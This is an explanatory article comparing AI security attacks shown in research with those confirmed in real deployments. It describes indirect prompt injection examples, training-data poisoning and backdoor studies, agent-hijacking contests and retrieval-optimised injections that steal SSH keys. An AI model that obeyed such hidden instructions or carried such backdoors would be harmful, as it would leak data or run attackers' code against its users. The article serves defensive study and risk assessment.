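# The gap between AI security risks announced in research papers and risks confirmed in deployed systems

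## What counts as a confirmed AI security risk

AI security is the study of how an attacker could turn an AI system against the people who use or run it, and of how to prevent that. Much of what the public hears about it comes from researchers who build an attack, test it and publish the result. In April 2026, however, Google's *AI threats in the wild* described a search of archived web pages for instructions aimed at AI systems. It reported few advanced attacks of the kind that researchers had published in 2025, and many of the instructions it did find came from website owners who seemed to be playing pranks or running experiments.

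That result has two possible explanations. The published attacks may be harder to use, or less worth using, than they appear in the papers. Or attackers may be using them in places that an archive of web pages does not cover, such as private email. Deciding between these explanations requires care about what the evidence can show and some familiarity with the attacks.

### How the attacks work

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a system in which a language model acts through tools, such as browsing, sending email or running code. The software around the model sends it a request, and the model's output names a tool and how to use it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, repeating this until the task is finished. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*,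 a post from the US research organisation MITRE, note that agents act with reduced human oversight. The person who set the task may never look at the intermediate steps.

In that cycle, the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just fetched all reach the model as one stream of text. David C (2025), writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, where a visitor types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. Language models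 have no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to favour their own instructions or mark outside text as data, and both make attacks less likely to work, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix the problem completely.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system may follow them as if its user had given them. (In a direct injection, the user types the hostile text.) Suppose a homeowner asks an agent to find a plumber and book a visit. One plumber's website contains white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to choose this firm and email the customer's contact list to a certain address. The homeowner can't see this text, but the agent extracts it without its colour, so the model receives it along with the homeowner's request. If the model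 treats the text as part of the request and the agent has access to email, the agent sends the contact list, and the homeowner sees only a confirmed booking.

The possible harm depends on which tools the assistant can use. An assistant that can only summarise the page will, at worst, give a false summary. If it can do more, David C advises developers to assume it could cause as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the same tools.

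Attackers can poison what a system learns or what it looks up. In training-data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, and Anthropic points out that anyone can publish something online that might end up in the training data. For example, a company that makes a poor bicycle lock could post several hundred invented reviews on cycling forums. If a developer later trained a model on those forums, the model could recommend the lock from memory, without searching and with no page to cite.

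A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Anthropic gives the example of a model that leaks sensitive data whenever the prompt contains an arbitrary phrase the attacker picked. A backdoor like this is hard to find because a tester who does not know the phrase has little reason to type it.

In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants material that a chatbot finds when it searches for an answer, without changing the model itself. A lock company, for example, might put up a page that poses as an independent laboratory test. When a cyclist asks which lock to buy, the chatbot finds the page and repeats the fake result. This can work as soon as a search engine has indexed the page, and the chatbot stops finding the page once it is removed. If the model was instead trained on planted forum posts, deleting them doesn't help, and the developer has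 to retrain or otherwise repair the model. The cyclist may read the same bad advice in either case, so telling the attacks apart requires checking whether the chatbot ran a search and what it found.

### Six stages of confirmation

An attack can be real in several senses, which a hypothetical case can illustrate. A small firm uses an agent that reads suppliers' invoices from its inbox and prepares the bank payments. An attacker could send an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to replace the supplier's account number with another.

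At first the attack is only *proposed*. An engineer argues in a blog post that it should work because of how such agents handle text. The argument may be good, but nobody has tried the attack.

For the attack to be *shown in a laboratory*, researchers build their own invoice agent, feed it a hundred doctored invoices and count how often the account number changes. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds. A rate of 40% would describe only that agent, running that model, on those invoices, and would not mean that criminals could rob 40% of firms. Security people call a working demonstration without a real victim a proof of concept.

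The attack is *shown on a live product* when the researchers subscribe to a commercial invoice service, send the doctored invoices to their own account and find the wrong number in the draft payment. This is much stronger evidence because the vendor's filters and approval screens were in place and could have stopped the attack. The evidence also goes out of date, so the claim should include the product's version and the date of the test.

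The attack counts as *attempted in the wild* only if a firm finds such an invoice in its inbox, sent by someone outside research for their own ends. The firm also needs some reason to rule out a security test. The invoice alone doesn't show whether the agent changed the number, but logs could. If they show that the agent read the hidden text and then replaced the number, the attack was *successful in the wild*. Firms without such logs will struggle to establish this, which is one reason David C recommends recording the model's full input and output and every use of a tool.

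The last category is *harm documented*, which means the money has left the account and a bank record, police report or court filing links the loss to that invoice. If a clerk noticed the strange number and cancelled the payment, the attack succeeded against the agent but did no financial harm.

Real attacks do not have to go through these stages in order, since criminals may use a technique before any researcher has written about it. An attack can also reach the last stage without being common, because one theft from one firm is enough. An attack's prevalence is the number of pages, hosts, users or systems it affects out of a stated total.

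Security organisations already have similar scales, though with fewer steps. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of evidence for the techniques in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "Demonstrated" ones have worked in a trial on a realistic AI system, and a threat actor has used "Realized" ones in a real incident. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* rates software flaws in general, from "Unreported" through "Proof-of-Concept" to "Attacked". The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited in the wild. For entry to the catalogue, CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts both attempted and successful exploitation, but not scanning, research or proofs of concept. The six stages correspond roughly to these scales as follows.

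| Stage | MITRE ATLAS | CERT/CC | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | No level | Unreported | Does not count |
| Shown in a laboratory | Feasible | Proof-of-Concept, if the code is public | Does not count |
| Shown on a live product | Demonstrated | Proof-of-Concept, if the code is public | Does not count |
| Attempted in the wild | Realized, on a loose reading of "used" | Attacked | Counts |
| Successful in the wild | Realized | Attacked | Counts |
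| Harm documented | Realized | Attacked | Counts |

None of the three scales has a separate level for documented harm, and two of them put failed and successful attempts at the same level. This works for system administrators, who want to patch a flaw as soon as anyone tries to exploit it, but it is less useful to readers who want to know how much damage an attack has done.

### What "in the wild" leaves open

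The phrase "in the wild" is similarly ambiguous in ordinary reporting. It can mean that a hostile text exists on a public page, that an AI system followed it, or that someone was harmed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The text is evidence of an attempted attack, but confirming that an attack succeeded would require evidence that an agent paid. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) counts the pages that carry such instructions, then tests in a separate experiment whether models comply.

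CISA classes an attack on a honeypot, a decoy computer set up to attract intruders, as attempted exploitation even if the attacker's code runs perfectly, because the attacker gets no real information. A flaw can reach CERT/CC's top level, "Attacked", without any attack, because a toolkit that makes attacking easier is enough, even a privately held one. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for use against AI agents. A finished toolkit could put a flaw at CERT/CC's top level, but on the six stages the attack would not count as attempted until somebody used the toolkit on a target.

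A report that a flaw "has been exploited" also gives little information about how often or how widely this happened. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs a model that forecasts which software flaws attackers will try to exploit. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, exploitation tends to come in bursts and is sometimes isolated or confined to one place. A claim avoids most of this problem if it gives the stage the attack reached and the total number of systems examined, as in "attempted on 40 of the 10,000 sites searched".

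### Two opposite errors

A demonstration that an attack works does not show that attackers are using it widely. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports observed exploitation for about 6% of published software vulnerabilities, and fewer than 5% of the exploited ones reached more than a tenth of organisations worldwide. These figures are a useful starting point, but they do not transfer directly to AI, because most of those vulnerabilities are flaws in particular products that a patch can remove, whereas prompt injection is a weakness that language models share. Still, they show that the publication of a flaw is weak evidence of its use. CISA similarly notes that releasing a proof of concept can make an attack more likely but does not mean that one has happened or will happen.

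It is also a mistake to treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety. The homeowner with the stolen contact list won't report the theft because they haven't noticed it, and a company that does notice an attack may prefer to keep quiet. Reports also come late. Cyentia found that, of the vulnerabilities that attackers eventually use, half were first attacked more than about four and a half months after publication. Official confirmation can take longer still. The security blogger Jericho (2024), in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) Thoughts*, argues that CISA's demand for rigorous proof makes its catalogue lag behind mass exploitation of some flaws. The 6% figure, too, covers only exploitation that somebody observed.

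In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) found that security practitioners rank prompt injection first among 20 candidate risks, while a ranking built from public incident records puts it around twelfth. Practitioners may be reacting to impressive demonstrations, and the records may also be missing most incidents. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that unreported incidents never enter their data. A lack of recorded attacks counts as evidence against a risk only if someone was looking for them with a method that would have detected them.

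### Who sees what

Academic researchers can show that an attack works on a system they have built or a public product they can test, but they seldom see a company's logs or meet a victim. AI companies can see in their own logs which attacks are attempted and whether defences stop them, but they choose what to publish. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes how this could bias the literature. Researchers can publish an attack on a company's product, while the company has little reason to describe its defences in as much detail, so the literature can look "attack-rich and defense-poor" even where the defences work. Vendors' rules on which reports they accept also affect what outsiders learn, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares those rules with incident records and academic research.

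Security firms watch their customers' networks, run honeypots and search the web, so they have good information about attempted attacks but less complete information about the outcomes. They also sell protection against the threats they describe. Journalists can interview victims and company spokespeople and read court papers, but they usually depend on others for the technical findings.

Database maintainers rely mostly on others' reports, which they filter. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, accepts only those observed in real operations, not just in a laboratory. To add a vulnerability to its catalogue, CISA requires evidence of exploitation, a CVE (a public identifier for one known vulnerability) and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. A flaw in an AI product may therefore be missing from CISA's catalogue even if attackers have exploited it, because it has no CVE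 or no remedy yet.

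## Laboratory attacks on training data and AI agents

Researchers usually test attacks on AI systems by planting the hostile material themselves. They add poisoned documents to their own training set, or put an instruction in an email their agent is about to open, and then measure what the model does. A real attacker first has to get the material into a system someone else controls, which can be the harder step, and only a few studies have tested it.

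### Getting poison into a dataset

By 2023, hundreds of papers had examined how poisoned training data could affect a model. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this work assumed an attacker could change the data. They knew of no real attack on a dataset gathered from the web and wanted to find out whether an outsider could carry one out.

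Carlini and colleagues' first method exploits the way very large image datasets are shared. Because of storage costs and copyright, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions instead of the images, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have let them expire. Anyone can buy such a domain and serve a different picture from the old address to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains in ten popular datasets and found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year.

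An attack would need far fewer images. The team replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it, aiming to make the model mislabel one chosen picture. This worked 60% of the time.

The second method targets the snapshots of Wikipedia that developers train on rather than the live site. Wikipedia publishes these snapshots twice a month. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if an attacker edits an article just before the software copies it, the snapshot keeps the edit even after a volunteer removes it from the site. The team used past records of how long such corrections took to estimate that an attacker could get changes into the snapshot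 copies of 6.5% of English articles. They considered the calculation conservative, but expected that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

The researchers did not poison any real data or edit Wikipedia. They bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the incoming requests, counting more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. Their server answered each request for a picture with a "not found" error. They showed on live systems that an attacker could gain access, but they showed the effect on a model only in the laboratory.

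Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned datasets by buying domains. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one in a dataset of 3.3 million images, where a domain speculator was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but could check only a few thousand of the millions of domains with altered images. This is fair evidence that nobody had poisoned those two datasets on a large scale by buying domains, but the search did not cover other ways of poisoning training data.

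The team told the maintainers of all ten datasets before publishing. Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a kind of fingerprint that lets the downloading software reject any picture that has changed. This check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize and recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly.

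### The 250-document study

For language models, researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reported that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough for three out of four kinds of attack to have a measurable effect on the finished chatbot. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 150,000 documents of about a thousand words each. Larger models train on more text, so it seemed that poisoning them would take more work.

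In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute) published a test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and the amount of training text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double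 the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until it meets the trigger and then produces gibberish. The team chose gibberish partly for convenience. According to Anthropic, researchers can measure it on a freshly pretrained model, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after further training.

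The team scored the results by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Random words have a very high perplexity. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the output had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the documents' share of the training text was more than 20 times smaller.

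Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text and explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage. In the runs with half and double the text, a model of a given size acquired the backdoor after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, which suggests that clean text does little to dilute the poison anyway. The team found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a different trigger that made it switch from English to German.

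The researchers also found an exception in that experiment. A model learns in steps, each based on a batch of examples, and the attack required more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned text for the attack to work. An attacker whose pages are scattered across a huge dataset would meet that condition without extra effort.

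The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack required.

Souly and colleagues state most of the study's important limits. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning and safety training developers do before releasing a model, and they say they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German-switching backdoor. Gibberish is also a mild harm, and more complex behaviours might require more poisoned documents.

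Anthropic argues that attackers have been limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any particular page into the training set, rather than by the number of documents they need, a point that recalls the work on expired domains. Its reasoning is that anyone who could guarantee that a developer would include one poisoned page could simply make that page longer. On this view, the 250-document result removes a smaller obstacle than it first appears to.

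### Later training stages and more harmful behaviour

In 2026, several teams took up the questions the study had left open. None pretrained a model larger than 13 billion parameters, so the effect of greater size is still unknown. The teams learned a good deal about later training and more dangerous behaviour.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor designed to do much more harm than produce gibberish. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained each one on only clean data to act as an agent that types commands into a computer. When the agent met the trigger, it was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

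The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up on that company's computers without the attacker doing anything, though the researchers invented all the paths they used. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the hostile command on 92.7% of test prompts with the file path and 10.5% with the punctuation. It almost never did so on ordinary prompts, and it performed as well as an unpoisoned agent on the usual tests, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

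Those percentages are based on a generous definition of success. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared at least once, so the chance on any single run is lower. They argue that this measure is realistic because an agent in daily use would encounter the trigger repeatedly.

Hu and colleagues also compared two ways of writing the poison. Fake transcripts, in which an assistant sees the trigger and gives the command, had a rate of only 3.2% for the file path. The 92.7% rate came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note in a software project's records that a certain path now calls for the command. The team suggests that later training easily overwrites a learned response but has no occasion to correct what the model has learned as a fact. This makes defense harder, because odd transcripts are much easier to filter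 for than one false sentence in a routine note.

This behaviour probably needs more than 250 documents, at least in this setup. A share of 0.1% meant about half a million documents. When the team cut that to 2,500, the agent gave the command on 1.4% of prompts with the punctuation trigger. The team had the budget for only one training run at that level, and the result is noisy, since a run with 50,000 documents scored just 0.8%. The backdoor survived in a weak form, but nobody has shown that a few hundred documents can reliably make a finished agent run an attacker's code.

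The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In the agent experiments, the success rate with the file path rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7%. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes a milder attack, in which planted comments on public discussion pages made models favour one name over another. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about the same at all sizes. After fine-tuning, about 40% of it remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion.

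The poisoned data taught models different behaviors in the two experiments. Fine-tuning may give a model many chances to express ordinary preferences but hardly any to handle an unusual file path, which would explain why the second behavior persists. This is a guess, and the two sets of models overlap in size only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Neither trend is a good basis for predicting how commercial models would behave, because they are far larger.

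Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that further training on clean tasks can strengthen a backdoor. They first fine-tuned two models on data that included poisoned examples, in which the model forwards the user's question to an outside server that an attacker could run. Afterward, the models contacted the server at most 0.2% of the time. The team then trained them on clean tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The server returned correct answers, so a model scored well on the rare occasions when it asked for help, and training made the habit more common. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, ended up contacting the server on about 98% of the training questions and 13% of questions from unfamiliar sources.

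This attack requires more than putting text on the web. The attacker has to run a server whose answers score better than the model's own, and the training environment has to allow internet connections. Lai and colleagues planted the poison in the fine-tuning data, but assume that an attacker could also plant it earlier, during pretraining. When they used a lower dose of poison, reinforcement learning did not revive the backdoor. They also tried to plant an advertisement through the server's answers. The share of the open model Qwen3-8B's recommendations that mentioned a certain brand of 3D printer rose from 7% to 68%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the text as advertising and refused to copy it.

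An attacker can publish a backdoored model instead of poisoning a dataset. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors can survive when developers train such a model further into a programming agent, and that an attacker can prepare the model beforehand to make survival more likely.

All of these results come from laboratory experiments, in which the researchers poisoned the data in their own training runs and knew which trigger to test.

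### Contests to break agents

Attacks on agents need no access to training. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) set out indirect prompt injection as a threat to real applications, and its experiments show how flexible the method is. In one, the researchers hid a short instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article read by a search assistant built on GPT-4. They placed a second instruction under a meaningless search term, so the attacker needed to plant only a short text on the page the user was likely to visit. In another, they encoded the instruction as an apparent jumble of letters, which a filter for suspicious words would have missed, and the model decoded it and complied.

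Demonstrations like these show that an attack is possible, but estimating how often it works takes many attempts on many models. The largest counts come from public contests run by the security company Gray Swan AI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their own rules in 44 simulated situations. In one situation, contestants had to get a shopping assistant to buy a gun even though it knew its user was 14 years old. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times, including at least once against every model in every situation.

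A little over 3% of attack attempts in this contest succeeded. The paper reports a higher overall success rate, 12.7%, because it divides by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. Measured per session, the success rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones. This gap is consistent with the idea that agents trust the material they fetch too much, although the two kinds of attack did not cover quite the same tasks.

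A second contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested only indirect injection. It added the condition that the agent had to take the harmful action without giving any sign of it in its reply. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent, and a fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then receives a harmless-looking list. Across 41 scenarios and 13 models, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

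Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single exchange, and warn against reading them as frequencies of real attacks. Unlike a criminal writing to a stranger's assistant, their contestants could see the whole conversation before writing, knew exactly which action they had to bring about, and found out at once whether an attempt had worked. Most importantly, they could also count on the agent receiving the hostile text.

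The averages are too reassuring because they include clumsy attempts by beginners, while a criminal can pick the best text available and send it to everyone. The organisers collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on all the others. Of these, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The few attacks that had worked on Opus were especially effective, succeeding between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One template, in which the agent is told that it is inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording.

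The models tested, all from 2025, differed widely in how well they resisted attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scored scenarios, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in none. General ability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. A developer's training methods seem to matter more.

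### Getting the hostile text retrieved

When a user asks a question of an agent with access to 50,000 emails, the software typically passes only a handful of them to the model. It converts each email into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. It converts the question in the same way and selects the emails with the closest embeddings. If the model receives only the top five, a hostile instruction in the sixth has no effect.

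Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, observe that most earlier experiments avoided the problem of getting the agent to retrieve hostile text. Some had the user ask about the latest email and made the hostile message the latest one. Others gave the agent a collection in which the hostile text was the only relevant document. Such tests measure whether the model obeys the hostile instruction, assuming it sees it.

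To measure the missing step, the team took 11 public collections of documents, the largest with 8.8 million, and 100 realistic questions for each. They added one hostile text per question and checked whether it ranked among the top five results. A plain hostile text never did in any collection, because an order to ignore all other information has little in common with a question about medicine or personal finance.

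They then got around the obstacle with a program that tries thousands of short strings of words in front of the hostile text, keeps those that bring its embedding closest to the expected question, generates similar strings, and repeats. Ten tokens were usually enough to get the text into the top five results nearly every time. On the two most difficult collections, about 15 tokens brought the rate above 80%. With OpenAI's embedding service, the search cost $0.21 per question. Collections with millions of documents were as easy to attack as small ones. The attack was harder when many genuine documents answered the question well, because they left less room for the hostile text in the top results.

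To use this method, the attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask, and it helps to know which embedding model the product uses. When Chang and colleagues prepared a text with one small open model and tested it against OpenAI's, it reached the top five results only 10% of the time. They acknowledge that they did not test products that combine embeddings with keyword search or rank the results a second time, either of which might stop the attack. They also did not test the attack on real deployments. The phrase "in the wild" in the paper's subtitle refers to realistic questions and document collections, not to attacks found outside research.

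The team then tested the whole sequence, from a user's question to the resulting harm. They loaded an agent with old emails from the energy company Enron, added one hostile message and asked ordinary questions about the user's work. The message contained instructions to run a program that would steal the user's SSH keys, files that give access to other computers. A single agent using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, ran the program in 2% to 4% of trials. When several GPT-4o agents shared the work, the rate rose to between 72% and 80%, probably because the agent that ran code received the program from another agent and never saw the suspicious email.

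A figure for one arrangement can thus be badly wrong for another that uses the same model. Results also depend on what the attacker asks for. The single agent that hardly ever ran the hostile program sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in more than 90% of trials. Few experiments cover the riskier arrangement of multiple agents. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, found that the attack studies they examined mostly used single agents.

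### From a laboratory rate to real compromises

An attack on an agent must succeed at several steps, and its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose employees at many companies use an agent to answer questions about their email, and an attacker sends one of them a hostile message. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** Each percentage applies only when the earlier steps have succeeded.

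| Step | Plain message | Message written to be retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| The message gets past the spam filter into the mailbox | 20% | 20% |
| The agent retrieves it when answering a question | 2% | 90% |
| The model obeys it | 90% | 90% |
| The agent has the permissions to do what it asks | 25% | 25% |
| No filter, approval screen or person stops the action | 20% | 20% |
| All five steps succeed | 0.018% | 0.81% |
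| Expected compromises per 1,000 messages | 0.18 | 8.1 |

A researcher who gives the plain message directly to the model would correctly report a 90% success rate. But an attacker who sent 1,000 such messages would have only about a 16% chance of compromising anyone.

Three changes can reverse this. The first is sending more messages. Email costs almost nothing to send, and at the same chance of success per message, ten million plain messages would produce about 1,800 compromises. The second is automating the weakest step, retrieval. The right-hand column changes only the chance of retrieval, as the method of Chang and colleagues might, and the number of victims rises 45-fold. The third is users giving their agents wider permissions and no longer approving each action. If that raised the chances of the last two steps to 80% each, a message written to be retrieved would have about a 10% chance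 of success overall.

With a better model that obeyed the attacker's instructions 0.5% of the time instead of 90%, the ten million plain messages would lead to about ten compromises instead of 1,800. A difference between models that looks academic in a contest can therefore matter a great deal to a company with many users. For the same reason, Dziemian and colleagues consider even low attack success rates a meaningful risk for agents that read thousands of outside texts a day.

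The calculation simplifies reality in two ways. First, the rate at which an agent obeys a hostile message in the laboratory may not hold when the agent has to retrieve the message. Skipping the retrieval step made an attack tested by Chang and colleagues look weaker than it was. When they gave their hostile program directly to an agent using the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, it ran the program in 4% of trials. When the agent had to find a message with the extra words in front, the rate was as high as 26%.

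A single attack can also compromise many victims at once. Suppose the attacker plants the plain text on one popular web page instead of in separate emails, with the same invented chances, and agents consult the page a million times. The average is 180 compromises, but there is an 80% chance that the site's moderators block the text and there are no compromises, and a 20% chance that they let it through and there are about 900. Several such attempts could fail completely, leaving nothing in any incident database, before one affected hundreds of people.

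## Reviews of the research and surveys of practitioners

Researchers began to study the gap between published attacks and real ones around 2020, before chatbots built on language models reached the general public. The early work covered machine learning in general, meaning software that learns from examples, such as spam filters, malware scanners and face recognition. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers on the security of such systems from the previous six years. In a survey Anderson cited, though, almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models. Anderson also described an exercise in which testers attacked Microsoft's machine-learning systems, and ordinary measures such as access controls and permissions mattered most.

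*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a situation very different from the one some forecasters expected, in which attackers would quickly put the research to use. The paper cites a 2020 prediction by the consultancy Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, so that a model misjudges it.

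### How attackers fooled working systems

Many published attacks use gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift a model's output, to find the changes that do the most damage. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", written by a team that included researchers from Meta and two security companies, uses three case studies from industry to argue that real attackers use much simpler tactics.

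The first describes how Facebook blocks spam. Papers on evading spam filters usually assume a single model that accepts or rejects each post, so an attacker can try thousands of versions and learn from each answer. Facebook has four layers of defence. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second checks whether the account is genuine, and the third looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. Thousands of rapid attempts would probably fail at the first layer, and a blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible.

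For the second case study, the team looked for adversarial examples in the records of a security company whose software recognises phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022 the software gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the most commonly targeted websites. The researchers reviewed about half of them, stopping when they had found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the model. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of these pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar ones against text-recognition software for decades.

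Apruzzese and colleagues admit that, without asking the attackers, they cannot prove how these pages were made. The sample also contains only pages that the software could not classify confidently. A very effective adversarial example would have been confidently rated "harmless" and never reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

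The third case study shows how researchers can misjudge the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. Research papers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries submitted to the detectors. By that measure, the winning attack took the least effort, with 320 queries compared with 9,982 for the fourth-placed team. But it took two experts 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals were doing. The third-placed contestant, working alone, needed 608 queries and finished in 12 days. A criminal who pays for labour might well prefer this contestant's method.

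The team also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 72% were about attacks. Images were the test material in 63%, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where criminals have an obvious motive. Just 20% included experiments on a real system, and 27% did not mention costs. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that these choices, repeated across the field, leave the systems that criminals actually attack largely unexamined, though they do not fault any single paper.

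If real attackers prefer simple methods that need little expertise, that is less reassuring for language models. Using gradients to fool an image classifier takes some mathematics, but anyone who can write a sentence can attempt a prompt injection. Prompt injection should therefore suit such attackers better than most of the attacks in those 88 papers.

### What access attackers have

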